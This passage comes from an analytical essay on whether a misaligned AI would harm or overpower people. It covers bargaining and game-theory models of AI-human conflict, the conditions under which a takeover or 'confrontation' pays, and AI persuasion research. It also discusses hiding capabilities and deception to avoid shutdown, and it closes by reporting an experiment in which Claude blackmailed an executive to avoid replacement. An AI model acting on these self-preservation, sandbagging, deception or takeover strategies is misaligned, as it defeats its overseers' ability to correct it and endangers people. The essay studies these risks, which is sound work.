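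Barnett replied that attacking people would be a bad idea for the machines at first, because people will still control most of the physical world and the survivors would retaliate. Later, when machines do most of the work, people could do little to retaliate, but they would also be much less of an obstacle. He compares them to hunter-gatherers today, who almost never interfere with his readers' plans, so nobody bothers to fight them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

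This is a good reason to doubt that a machine will attack as soon as it can. But it might still attack later, because the reason to attack and the difficulty of attacking both shrink over time, and the difficulty may shrink faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving people alone would reduce a machine's output by 10%, and attacking them would reduce it by 30%. The machine leaves them alone. Years later, leaving them alone would reduce its output by only 0.1%, but attacking them would reduce it by 0.01%, so the machine would produce more by attacking.

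A powerful machine might not need to attack even then. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion by spending less than a trillionth of its resources on protection. That would spare lives, but it would still be a takeover if the protection meant permanently controlling what people may build.

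### What indifference needs in order to be harmless

Barnett's argument concerns deliberate attacks, and a machine can harm people without one. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, accepts that a machine could leave people no worse off if it can get what it wants without taking anything they have. Four conditions make this more likely:

- *The goal can be fully met.* Once the controller of our bottle factory has made the 10,000 bottles in its order, more sand is of no use to it. If its goal is to make as many bottles as possible, it can always use more.
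- *The horizon is short.* A machine that cares only about this afternoon has no use for a power station that takes two years to build.
- *The resources it needs are available elsewhere.* A machine that runs on solar panels in orbit doesn't need anyone's farmland.
- *People cannot or do not interfere.* The coffee robot has no reason to disable someone who will never touch its switch.

None of these is enough alone. A machine can complete an order for a trillion bottles, but it may empty the town's reservoir first. A short time horizon can also work against people as well as for them. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research observes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an impatient machine has less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal. But if it took over anyway, it might not delay its building work by a month to move people out of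 the way.

The third condition is also weaker than it looks. The asteroids and the other planets contain far more material than people will ever use, but Soares argues that an indifferent machine would mine the asteroids and would also use the Earth if it gained more there than it used up. Resources elsewhere protect people only if the machine needs a limited amount, or if taking people's resources is more trouble than it is worth.

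### How indifference could kill

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of the danger in 2008, when he wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Taken literally, this gives an AI little reason to kill people, because all the people alive weigh around 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth.

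Soares extends the remark to everything alive, because plants and animals contain energy that a machine could burn. From memory, he estimates that a square metre of living things contains about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. If that is roughly right, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as the Sun gives off in less than a hundredth of a second. A machine that used the whole Sun would gain very little from this, but it might collect the energy anyway if it didn't care about living things.

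People are more vulnerable to damage to the things they depend on. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth, such as damage to the climate, are much more likely to kill people than a machine that blocks out the Sun. Heat alone could be enough to kill them, even if the machines were only building power stations and ignoring the effect on the climate. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines doubled energy use on Earth every year, they would release as much heat as the absorbed sunlight in about 13 years. The planet would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now, and because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the surface would warm by roughly 50°C.

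Companies run by people also pollute, but Byrnes points out that their managers want breathable air. A machine doesn't need to breathe, so any limit on its pollution would have to come from its designers or from the law.

Competition for land and energy could be just as deadly, and it might be legal. In an invented example, a hectare of wheat earns a farmer $1,000 a year and a hectare of solar panels earns a machine $5,000. The machine can offer $2,000 in rent, which the landowner will gladly accept. If machines do this across whole continents, bread becomes more expensive until people without land or savings can't buy it. Mohseni argues more generally that people can lose what they live on without a war, because a machine may outbid them for land, energy and materials. Even the economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites as an optimist about human jobs, allows that if energy can be turned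 into more computing, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

Landowners would profit from this for a while. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on income from what they own, as pensioners do, under laws that machines also accept. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce those laws. If people no longer have any power over the machines, only another AI that cares about people or a restraint built into the machines could do so, and people's safety would then depend on that enforcement rather than on the machines' indifference.

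### Whether people would be like animals in a cleared forest

Writers on this subject often compare people's prospects with those of wild species. A company that clears a forest for farmland may wipe out a beetle it has never heard of, even though nobody hated the beetle and it would not have hindered farming.

Barnett raises this comparison against himself and gives three reasons to doubt it:

- People can negotiate, trade and keep agreements, so others can make room for them in a way that isn't possible with a beetle.
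- Machines may adopt rules that protect weaker agents, because better machines will one day overtake them too. People similarly protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old.
- People might improve their own abilities enough to keep up, perhaps by running their minds on computers.

The most important difference between people and beetles is that people can negotiate. But negotiating helps only if the machine wants something from people or expects trouble from them, and Barnett's own argument assumes that both will fade. Byrnes doubts that rules protecting the weak would last. He argues that most people follow such rules because they care about being decent and respected, while purely selfish agents would follow them only as long as someone could force them to. Machines could also agree to protect obsolete machines without including people. Whether people can keep up with machines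 depends on how fast the machines improve.

The comparison is weak in other ways. Species that die out when a forest is cleared often live nowhere else, whereas people live on every continent and can build shelters. People also help to design the machines, while forest animals had no part in designing the company that cleared the forest. But some wildlife survives because people like it and campaign for it, and a wholly indifferent machine wouldn't make that effort for people.

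Barnett's hunter-gatherers have a similar history. They seldom get in anyone's way today partly because farmers and settlers took most of their land. Their weakness gave others less reason to fight them, but it didn't protect their land.

Horses are another common example. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, and Soares says the remaining ones exist because some people enjoy having them. But horse numbers fell because people controlled their breeding and had less use for them. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so their numbers would fall in the same way only if machines gained control of what people need to live.

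### The price of a little sunlight

The Sun is the most obvious thing for an ambitious machine to want. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun is only eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth. A machine might surround it with a *Dyson sphere*, a swarm or shell of collectors that captures its light. The Earth would then freeze unless the machine left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

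The gap would be small. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, and the Earth blocks a disc of that sphere:

share of sunlight = πr² / 4πd² = (6,371 km / (2 × 149,600,000 km))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The machine would give up about 0.014 seconds of that output to leave the Earth a full year of sunlight. Some technology enthusiasts conclude that it would surely let us have that much.

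Yudkowsky (2024) disagrees in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He puts the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune at $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to send that sum to anyone who asked, but he doesn't. Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could buy the sunlight, since they would need to offer something the machine valued at least as highly.

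He is right that a sacrifice being small is not a reason to make it. A machine that cared only about computing would take the last 0.014 seconds of sunlight because it could compute a little more with it. But the comparison to Arnault doesn't fit the rest of the argument. Refusing to send a stranger $77 is very different from killing the stranger to get $77, and even most selfish people wouldn't kill for it. The real disagreement is over whether a machine would have any such reluctance.

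Christiano thinks an advanced AI could easily care slightly about the civilisation that made it, because he expects its preferences to be messy, as people's are. People would spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, about $100 a year, on things that matter little to them. They protect landscapes they will never visit, and some want fictional characters to be treated well. He could accept a probability as low as 50% that an advanced AI would care slightly about people, but not 10%.

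Soares replies that making a machine care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right values altogether. He also suspects that slight concern might not save us. People who protect nature might still want to redesign it so that wild animals suffer less, and a machine with a similar attitude might replace us with an improved imitation. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that slight concern for something else could also be fatal, because a machine with a faint wish to restore ecosystems or cure cancer might act on it by clearing the planet of people.

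### When a tiny share is still a galaxy

Greenblatt expects the delay to matter more than the lost sunlight, since a machine would have to move people into shelters, or do its heaviest building in space, before it could expand at full speed. He thinks shelters would delay it by less than a year and probably by less than a month. Some distant galaxies would move out of reach during that time because the universe is expanding, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the machine could ever use.

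The commenter objects that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1% for apples.

Whether slight concern for people is enough to save them therefore depends on how the machine values very large amounts. Suppose it can reach a billion galaxies and would lose one of them by sparing people. If every galaxy is worth the same to it, it will spare people only if it values their survival more than one galaxy. If each extra galaxy matters less than the one before, the value of its holdings might grow with their logarithm. Doubling its holdings would then add about 0.7 to their value, and losing one galaxy would subtract only about 0.000000001. The machine would spare people if it valued their survival at more than this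 loss.

Greenblatt defines slight concern as a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources for something, however much that billionth would buy. He says this doesn't assume that extra galaxies matter less. He thinks people have this kind of concern, because even those who try to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy. He agrees that a machine that cared only about how matter ends up arranged wouldn't share this reluctance. Another commenter calls it absurd to expect an advanced mind to ignore scale as people do. Nobody has a machine of this kind to test, so both sides are reasoning from analogy.

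A machine that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if someone else rewarded it for doing so, even if people had nothing to offer. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their machines, in some other version of events, could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have won and reward those that treat people kindly. A machine that had really won couldn't be sure that it wasn't in such a test. Aliens might also offer it something in return for keeping people alive. Greenblatt's possible motives include *acausal trade*, in which two parties who never communicate each do what the other would want because each can predict how the other will behave.

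Soares finds it plausible that a machine would store people's brain patterns and sell them to aliens, but says that people who ask whether AI would leave them alone are not picturing this. A buyer might prefer a stored copy to a living population. These trade proposals are much more speculative than the point about slight concern, and there is no evidence that such a buyer exists. But Greenblatt's estimates depend heavily on them, because trade accounts for about 60% of his hope that a machine would care about people, and kindness for only 40%.

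### How many people would die

Writers disagree about how deadly a takeover would be, even when they assume one has happened. In a 2023 post, Soares argues that a machine with no concern for people would kill everyone if it could use more resources. He gives no probability, and he leaves aside the separate argument that machines will lack that concern. He adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival, so even a machine with plenty of resources would have a reason to remove them.

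Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%. He thinks three other causes are each more likely than simple indifference. He considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely, because a system that expands a few days faster than its rivals may gain a much larger share of everything. Weaker systems might also kill people to make their threats credible or to prevent people from fighting back. And some systems might have goals that conflict with our survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre. Soares thinks conflict between AI systems is less likely than Christiano does, because he thinks a single system could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

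Yudkowsky and Soares went further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a flat prediction. An unsympathetic review in Mindplex, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, summarises their thesis as the claim that, without drastic restrictions, any laboratory or country that builds superintelligent AI dooms everyone.

Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He estimates that about half of the people alive would die on average and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. They divide the deaths among three causes:

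| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About a quarter of people die on average |
| A motive to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which gives the overall figure:

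0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

The estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on whether the machine has some motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that it has at least a small one, and a 20% chance that a small one would not be enough. The chance that people survive for this reason is then 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. A reader of his post put the chance of any such motive at only 10% to 15%. With 15%, the same calculation gives a 12% chance of survival. The chance of such a motive, which no experiment has measured, could explain most of the difference between Greenblatt's view and the book's.

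Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he put the chance that a machine would care enough on its own to spare people at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give it a reason to spare them at about 75%, provided that it cares about such trade and nobody offers more for something else. He also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%.

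Greenblatt's estimate of deaths during the takeover itself relies partly on human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's population. Several commenters thought this comparison too comforting. They argued that coup leaders want a country to govern, so mass killing would destroy what they hope to gain. A machine without an appetite for power would not need subjects, and in this respect it might be more dangerous than a tyrant. Greenblatt replied that killing many people early could provoke a stronger response, while a machine that waited could keep human allies and build up control. He expects more deaths if the machines are relatively weak, because it would be harder for them to win without killing people.

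## When violence would pay: fighting compared with bargaining and quieter means

Even a machine that would gain from having people out of its way has reasons not to start a war. Wars destroy power stations and computers that both sides want, and the attacker may lose. States have similar reasons to avoid war, and political scientists have long studied why they still fight wars that often leave both sides worse off than a settlement would.

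### Why some deal beats a war

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two sides want to divide something worth 1 in total. They can agree on shares, or they can fight, in which case the winner takes everything and both sides bear losses. Suppose an AI would win with probability 0.4 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting:

AI's expected result from war: 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3

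people's expected result from war: 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5

The AI does better with any share above 0.3 than by fighting. People do better with any share above 0.5, which leaves the AI less than 0.5. Both sides therefore prefer any AI share between 0.3 and 0.5 to war. This is the *bargaining range*, and its width of 0.2 equals what the two sides together would lose by fighting. If the AI's chance of winning were 0.8 instead, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, which is just as wide.

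The sceptic's claim that violence is wasteful is much stronger in this form, because it holds whatever the machine wants. But it gives us no reason to expect the machine to ignore people. The AI can insist on a share of at least 0.3 only because it could fight. If it gets its share by threatening to kill people, that counts as violence in our sense, even if nobody dies.

### Why the deal might fail

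In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied this model to AI systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. He argues that these systems wouldn't need a government of their own, because separate systems could pool money online or fight as guerrillas inside an existing country. He thinks the standard causes of war would be unusually strong between people and AI.

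One cause is disagreement about who would win. If the AI puts its chance at 0.7, it demands at least 0.6. If people put the AI's chance at 0.4, they offer at most 0.5, and no share satisfies both. This happens when the two sides are together so optimistic that the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds people's estimate by more than the combined losses from fighting. Here the gap is 0.3 and the losses are 0.2. If the AI put its chance at 0.3 and people put it at 0.5, the AI would accept 0.2 and people would offer up to 0.6, so a deal would be easier to reach.

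Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds of victory would be hard to judge. We can't infer from a multiple-choice test score how well an AI system would fight. Biological weapons might not harm it, and nobody has fought such a war before. He accepts that two equally uncertain sides might still agree on the odds. But he expects people and AI systems to analyse evidence differently, and each side would have a reason to bluff. People who assume that machines will always be docile might also put their chance of victory at 100%.

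Mohseni gives a reason to expect people to be too confident. If people would halt an AI they knew to be highly capable, the AI has a reason to seem weaker than it is, as long as hiding its abilities requires little enough sacrifice and is likely enough to go undetected. This is true even of an AI that cares about people, provided that it also values continuing its work. People would then overestimate their chances of winning a fight and offer the AI too little when bargaining.

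A deal can also fail when both sides agree on the odds, because the odds may change. Suppose both expect the AI's chance of winning to rise from 0.4 to 0.9. By fighting now, people can expect 0.5. Later, the AI could expect 0.8 from a war, so it would accept no less, and people would get at most 0.2. The AI might promise to settle for 0.4, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger. This commitment problem gives people a reason to strike first, and gives an AI that foresees this a reason to strike before they do. People might strike first by switching the AI off, which injures nobody, but the AI's first strike might be much more violent.

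People would have less reason to fight now if they expected a smaller change. If they expected the AI's chance to rise only to 0.5, they could hope for up to 0.6 later. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can keep adjusting a deal when power shifts gradually. He worries more about sudden jumps, which might come from AI systems that improve AI. His historical examples of attacks on a growing threat include Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. He proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, and in this model even slowing them would help.

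Some agreements shift the balance of power. An AI becomes weaker as soon as it agrees to keep a working off switch, and stronger if it wins the right to improve itself. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over high ground such as the Golan Heights, which gives a military advantage to whoever gets it. An off switch is therefore one of the hardest things for the two sides to bargain over.

His last cause concerns how far a war would spread once it had begun. Suppose that each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Let *q* be the chance that the opponent holds back:

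limited war: 0.4*q*

total war: 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.2*q*

Holding back is better only if *q* is above 0.5. *Focal points* help human enemies build that much confidence. These are obvious lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. They work partly because the two sides are alike, so a government that bombs cities can expect to lose some of its own. An AI might have no civilians or cities, and its computers might be in human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some likeness, for instance by giving AI systems a territory in Antarctica or publishing a list that pairs each human city with a cluster of computers.

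He also says the analysis doesn't apply to systems dramatically stronger than people. We don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill, because they can't do us much harm. If an AI had a 0.999 probability of winning and would lose only 0.0001 of the total by fighting, it would accept no deal that gave it less than 0.9989 of the total. A deal could still be slightly better than war for both sides, but it would leave people with about a thousandth of the total.

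### Attacking and ignoring

Sceptics advise the machine to ignore people. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib analyse a game in which people and AI can each ignore or attack the other side (Salib and Goldstein, 2026, *AI Rights for Human Safety*). Ignoring means pursuing one's own goals, and attacking means trying to disempower the other side for good, which includes deleting or retraining an AI. They start from current law, under which an AI system is somebody's property. The owner may delete or retrain it if its goals differ from the owner's, and courts and police will support the owner. The table gives the AI's payoff first and people's second.

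| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if they had ignored each other. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

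The result depends on the assumption that a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If a failed attack left the attacker with nothing, attacking would be worth more than the 3,000 from peace only if its chance of success were above 60%. Below that, the AI's best reply to being ignored would be to ignore people too, and the sceptic's advice would be sound as long as people also kept the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

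In this game, threatening to punish the AI won't deter it, because it already expects deletion. Giving it a right not to be deleted might help. People could still make it work for them, but they would have to let it keep a share of the proceeds. In one version the AI gets 1,500 if it obeys, more than the 1,000 it gets by fighting, while people keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they get by ignoring it. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split works. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, which would leave them less than 2,999, and they could get 3,000 by ignoring it. The AI might also doubt that people would respect a right they could profit from breaking.

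Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Without an enforceable contract, each side would do best to take what the other offered and give nothing back. A court can remove that incentive by making whoever breaks the agreement pay damages. Without property rights, anyone could take the AI's earnings.

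A contract not to start a war would be useless, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But the two sides can make small trades repeatedly. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have made from a surprise attack.

That calculation treats a trade in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more of them were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.01 = 300. For the series to reach 5,000, each trade must be worth no more than 0.06% less than the one before. The same arithmetic applies if the AI expects a small chance each time that trading will end. Larger trades would allow a much larger discount. If each were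 worth 100, an AI that discounted them by 2% would be indifferent between trading and attacking.

Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Contract rights can make peace possible, but each side must also trust the other to choose it. Salib and Goldstein cite encouraging evidence from human conflicts, with lower levels of religious conflict in Indian cities that had a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases each community had something to offer the other, which may not remain true of people and AI.

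### How cheap an attack would have to be

A model published in January 2026 puts a number on how much an AI should be willing to lose in a takeover. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an AI that earns a reward of 1 at every time step while it runs. At each step there is a 1% chance that people switch it off permanently. It values each step's reward at 99% of the previous one's. It can instead "confront" people, which means giving up one step's reward and paying a one-off cost to remove the risk of shutdown for good:

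cooperate: 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25

confront: 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) − cost = 99 − cost

The AI does better by confronting people if it loses less than about 48.75 steps' worth of reward by doing so. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The table shows how the threshold changes if we alter one assumption at a time. If a takeover fails, we assume that the AI still takes the loss from confrontation and gets no reward afterwards.

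| Assumption | Highest cost at which confronting people pays |
|---|---|
| As in the original example | 48.75 |
| Takeover succeeds 80% of the time | 28.95 |
| Takeover succeeds 50% of the time | Never pays |
| Chance of shutdown is 0.1% per step | 8.0 |
| Each step is worth 90% of the one before | Never pays |

The AI therefore needs at least a 51% chance of success even if an attack has no other downside. If the AI can lower its risk of shutdown by being useful or persuasive, it has much less to gain from fighting people. If that risk is 0.1% and a takeover succeeds 80% of the time, the AI is never better off confronting them.

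Saklakov claims more than this model supports. He argues that an AI without built-in concern for people will almost always have a reason to confront them, citing theorems by Turner and colleagues. But those theorems concern avoiding shutdown, and by his own threshold such an AI cooperates when it would lose enough by attempting a takeover. "Confronting" also covers disabling an off switch or evading oversight, so an AI with reason to confront people might still not need violence. He represents an AI's concern for people as an enormous loss from confrontation, which amounts to assuming that such an AI never attacks.

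His account of how people would respond is more useful. If people know that the AI would lose nothing by turning on them, they have a reason to shut it down before it can do so. Like Goldstein's power shifts, this could start a conflict before the AI had done anything wrong. Even an AI that would never attack therefore has to be able to convince people that it wouldn't.

### Peace on bad terms

Avoiding war isn't enough to make people better off than they were before AI. In Fearon's example, people had all of the total before the AI arrived, and in a deal they keep between 0.5 and 0.7 of it. If they keep 0.6, the total must grow by two thirds for them to be as well off as before.

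Mohseni develops this point into a model of what people can get from an AI that doesn't care about them. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, which for people may be much less than they had before AI. They can insist on more only if the AI depends on their work or they can do it serious damage.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive, so that people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. If the AI would produce 80% as much without people, their help accounts for 20% of its output, and it can leave them up to 20% of the resources without being worse off than it would be without them. If it would produce 95% as much without them, it will leave them at most 5%, which is half of what they need. People who could also destroy 8% of the AI's output might still get enough, because 5% and 8% add up to more than 10%. But if the AI's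 output grew tenfold and people could do no more damage than before, they could destroy only 0.8% of it, and the total of 5.8% would be too little.

People with enough leverage for a good deal may still not get one. An AI that can wait longer or commit more firmly may pay people only enough to keep them working. If several groups can supply what it needs, they will undercut one another. Mohseni concludes that leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as a supply of advanced chips. The owners might live very well while other people have nothing to bargain with.

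This is a serious problem for the plan to keep the peace through contracts, because an AI that no longer gains from trade has no reason to continue it. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most powerful systems, which may need nothing from people, but they expect people's work to remain valuable for longer than many assume. Even an AI that could do everything better than people might leave them the tasks where its advantage was smallest and spend its time on more valuable ones. Mohseni accepts that this would make people useful, but whether they could live on their earnings depends on how much their work adds.

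Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that AI will become independent of people. The assumption could be wrong if new tasks for people keep appearing. If it is right, violence becomes less necessary as people grow weaker, as Barnett argued. People would still not be safe, because the machine could offer them very little and they would accept, since fighting would leave them with even less.

### Gaining control without a fight

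A machine that needs somebody's permission could also try to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the main task, participants each rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' ratings, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

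| Persuader | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI, they reached 9.7 points, still about four points behind it. In another experiment, AI systems raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

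Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human persuaders. Such a gap could matter a lot in a vote. If nine officials all oppose a plan that needs five votes, and each independently has a 48% chance of changing sides, the plan passes about 45% of the time, compared with about 10% if each has a 30% chance.

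Officials deciding whether to give up control of a machine would probably be harder to persuade than volunteers discussing a policy that had little immediate effect on them. The volunteers also gave their final ratings right after the conversation, before they could check what they had heard or discuss it with anyone else. The AI's advantage also seems to depend on how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Officials could impose the same limits, but this would make an AI adviser much less useful.

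Deception can succeed where honest persuasion would fail. Salib and Goldstein point to CICERO, an AI system that played the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average person, partly by forming alliances with people and then breaking them. The consequences of a broken promise in Diplomacy end with the game, but a machine working towards a takeover might have to keep its plans secret for years. If there were a 1% chance of discovery each week, the secret would have about a 59% chance of lasting a year and a 7% chance of lasting five. Deception therefore suits a machine that needs to hide only briefly, or one whose overseers rarely check its work.

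A machine could also gain bargaining power by making people depend on it. In Fearon's example, people lose 0.1 if they fight. Suppose their hospitals and food supplies come to depend on the AI, so that they would lose 0.4 instead. Their expected result from war falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the AI can push them into giving it as much as 0.8, although it is no more likely to win than before. Trade makes war less attractive, as Salib and Goldstein hope, but if only one side becomes dependent, that side also has to accept worse terms.

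People might create this dependence themselves, without any AI planning it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that gradual progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until people could not recover it, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine. In their view, institutions have served people partly because they needed human work and thought. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If nearly all its revenue came from automated companies, it would have less reason to listen to their complaints.

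If people depended on the machines too much to switch them off, this might amount to a takeover by the machines. A few company owners controlling everything through obedient machines would not, though most people might find it hard to tell the two situations apart.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. People could interrupt it by striking or by electing a government that restricts automation, and both would be easier while the economy still needed human labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* also treats the outcome as avoidable, though only with substantial effort, including international coordination. The main difficulty is that each step may be profitable or popular, so people have no obvious moment to resist.

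Quiet methods usually leave factories intact and give people less reason to fight back, but most of them take time. An AI that expects to be shut down tomorrow doesn't have years to make itself indispensable, so it might try force if it had some chance of success and nothing to lose. Force could also appeal to an AI racing a rival, or to one so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting. Otherwise, an AI with enough time would usually do better to persuade people, trade with them or deceive them.

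### What coups and revolts suggest

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, and just under half (227) succeeded. A coup needs far fewer people than a revolution, but it depends on many others standing aside. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that even armed plotters win mainly by persuading the rest of the army that they have already won. This is why they are so keen to capture radio and television stations.

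In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Many aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think peaceful campaigns attract more people and make soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

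Later work is less favourable to peaceful protest. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, though only 8% of violent ones had. The political scientist Alexei Anisin has argued that the original data left out relevant campaigns and counted some as nonviolent even though protesters had rioted or thrown stones. In his analysis, the advantage of strict nonviolence is much smaller. Movements also choose their methods to suit their circumstances. If people take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, violent campaigns will fail more often even if violence is no less effective.

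Taken at face value, these rates would discourage the AI in Saklakov's example, which needs a 51% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. Violent campaigns succeed far less often than that, and coups slightly less often. The rates come from people who decided to try, often after judging that they had a good chance, so an attempt at a random moment would probably do worse.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that the figures apply to machines. Peaceful movements win partly because soldiers are reluctant to shoot at crowds that may include their neighbours, and few soldiers would be as reluctant to attack a data centre. An AI could still go on strike, as peaceful movements sometimes do, if the economy depended on its work. It could also find reliable allies more easily than human plotters can, by running many copies of itself, although a flaw in one copy would probably be in all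 of them.

The greatest difference between human rebels and an AI is that the AI might not need people to obey it. Human rebels and plotters need others to fight for them or at least stand aside, and a massacre can turn those people against them. An AI that relied on human soldiers and engineers would face the same problem. But if it controlled enough weapons, power stations and chip factories without human help, it would no longer need anyone's cooperation, and we could learn little about its chances from past human revolts.

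## How AI systems have acted when harming people served their task

Models of war and bargaining assume that a machine weighs its options and picks the best one. Researchers have tested what existing language models do by giving them simulated jobs in which harming someone would help them keep working or protect a goal.

### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known of these experiments is Anthropic's 2025 study of what it calls *agentic misalignment*, led by Aengus Lynch. The researchers had a model oversee email at an invented company, Summit Bridge. In the main scenario, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model reads that an executive called Kyle is about to replace it with another AI system and is having an affair. In one run, which Boudry quotes in his essay for Human Progress, Claude told Kyle to "cancel the 5pm wipe" or everyone concerned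 would hear about the affair.

The researchers varied two sources of pressure on the model, a conflict of goals and the threat of replacement. Goals conflicted when, for example, the model had instructions to serve American interests and the new system would serve different ones. Either pressure was enough to produce harmful behaviour, according to remarks by Lynch that the blogger thezvi collected in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

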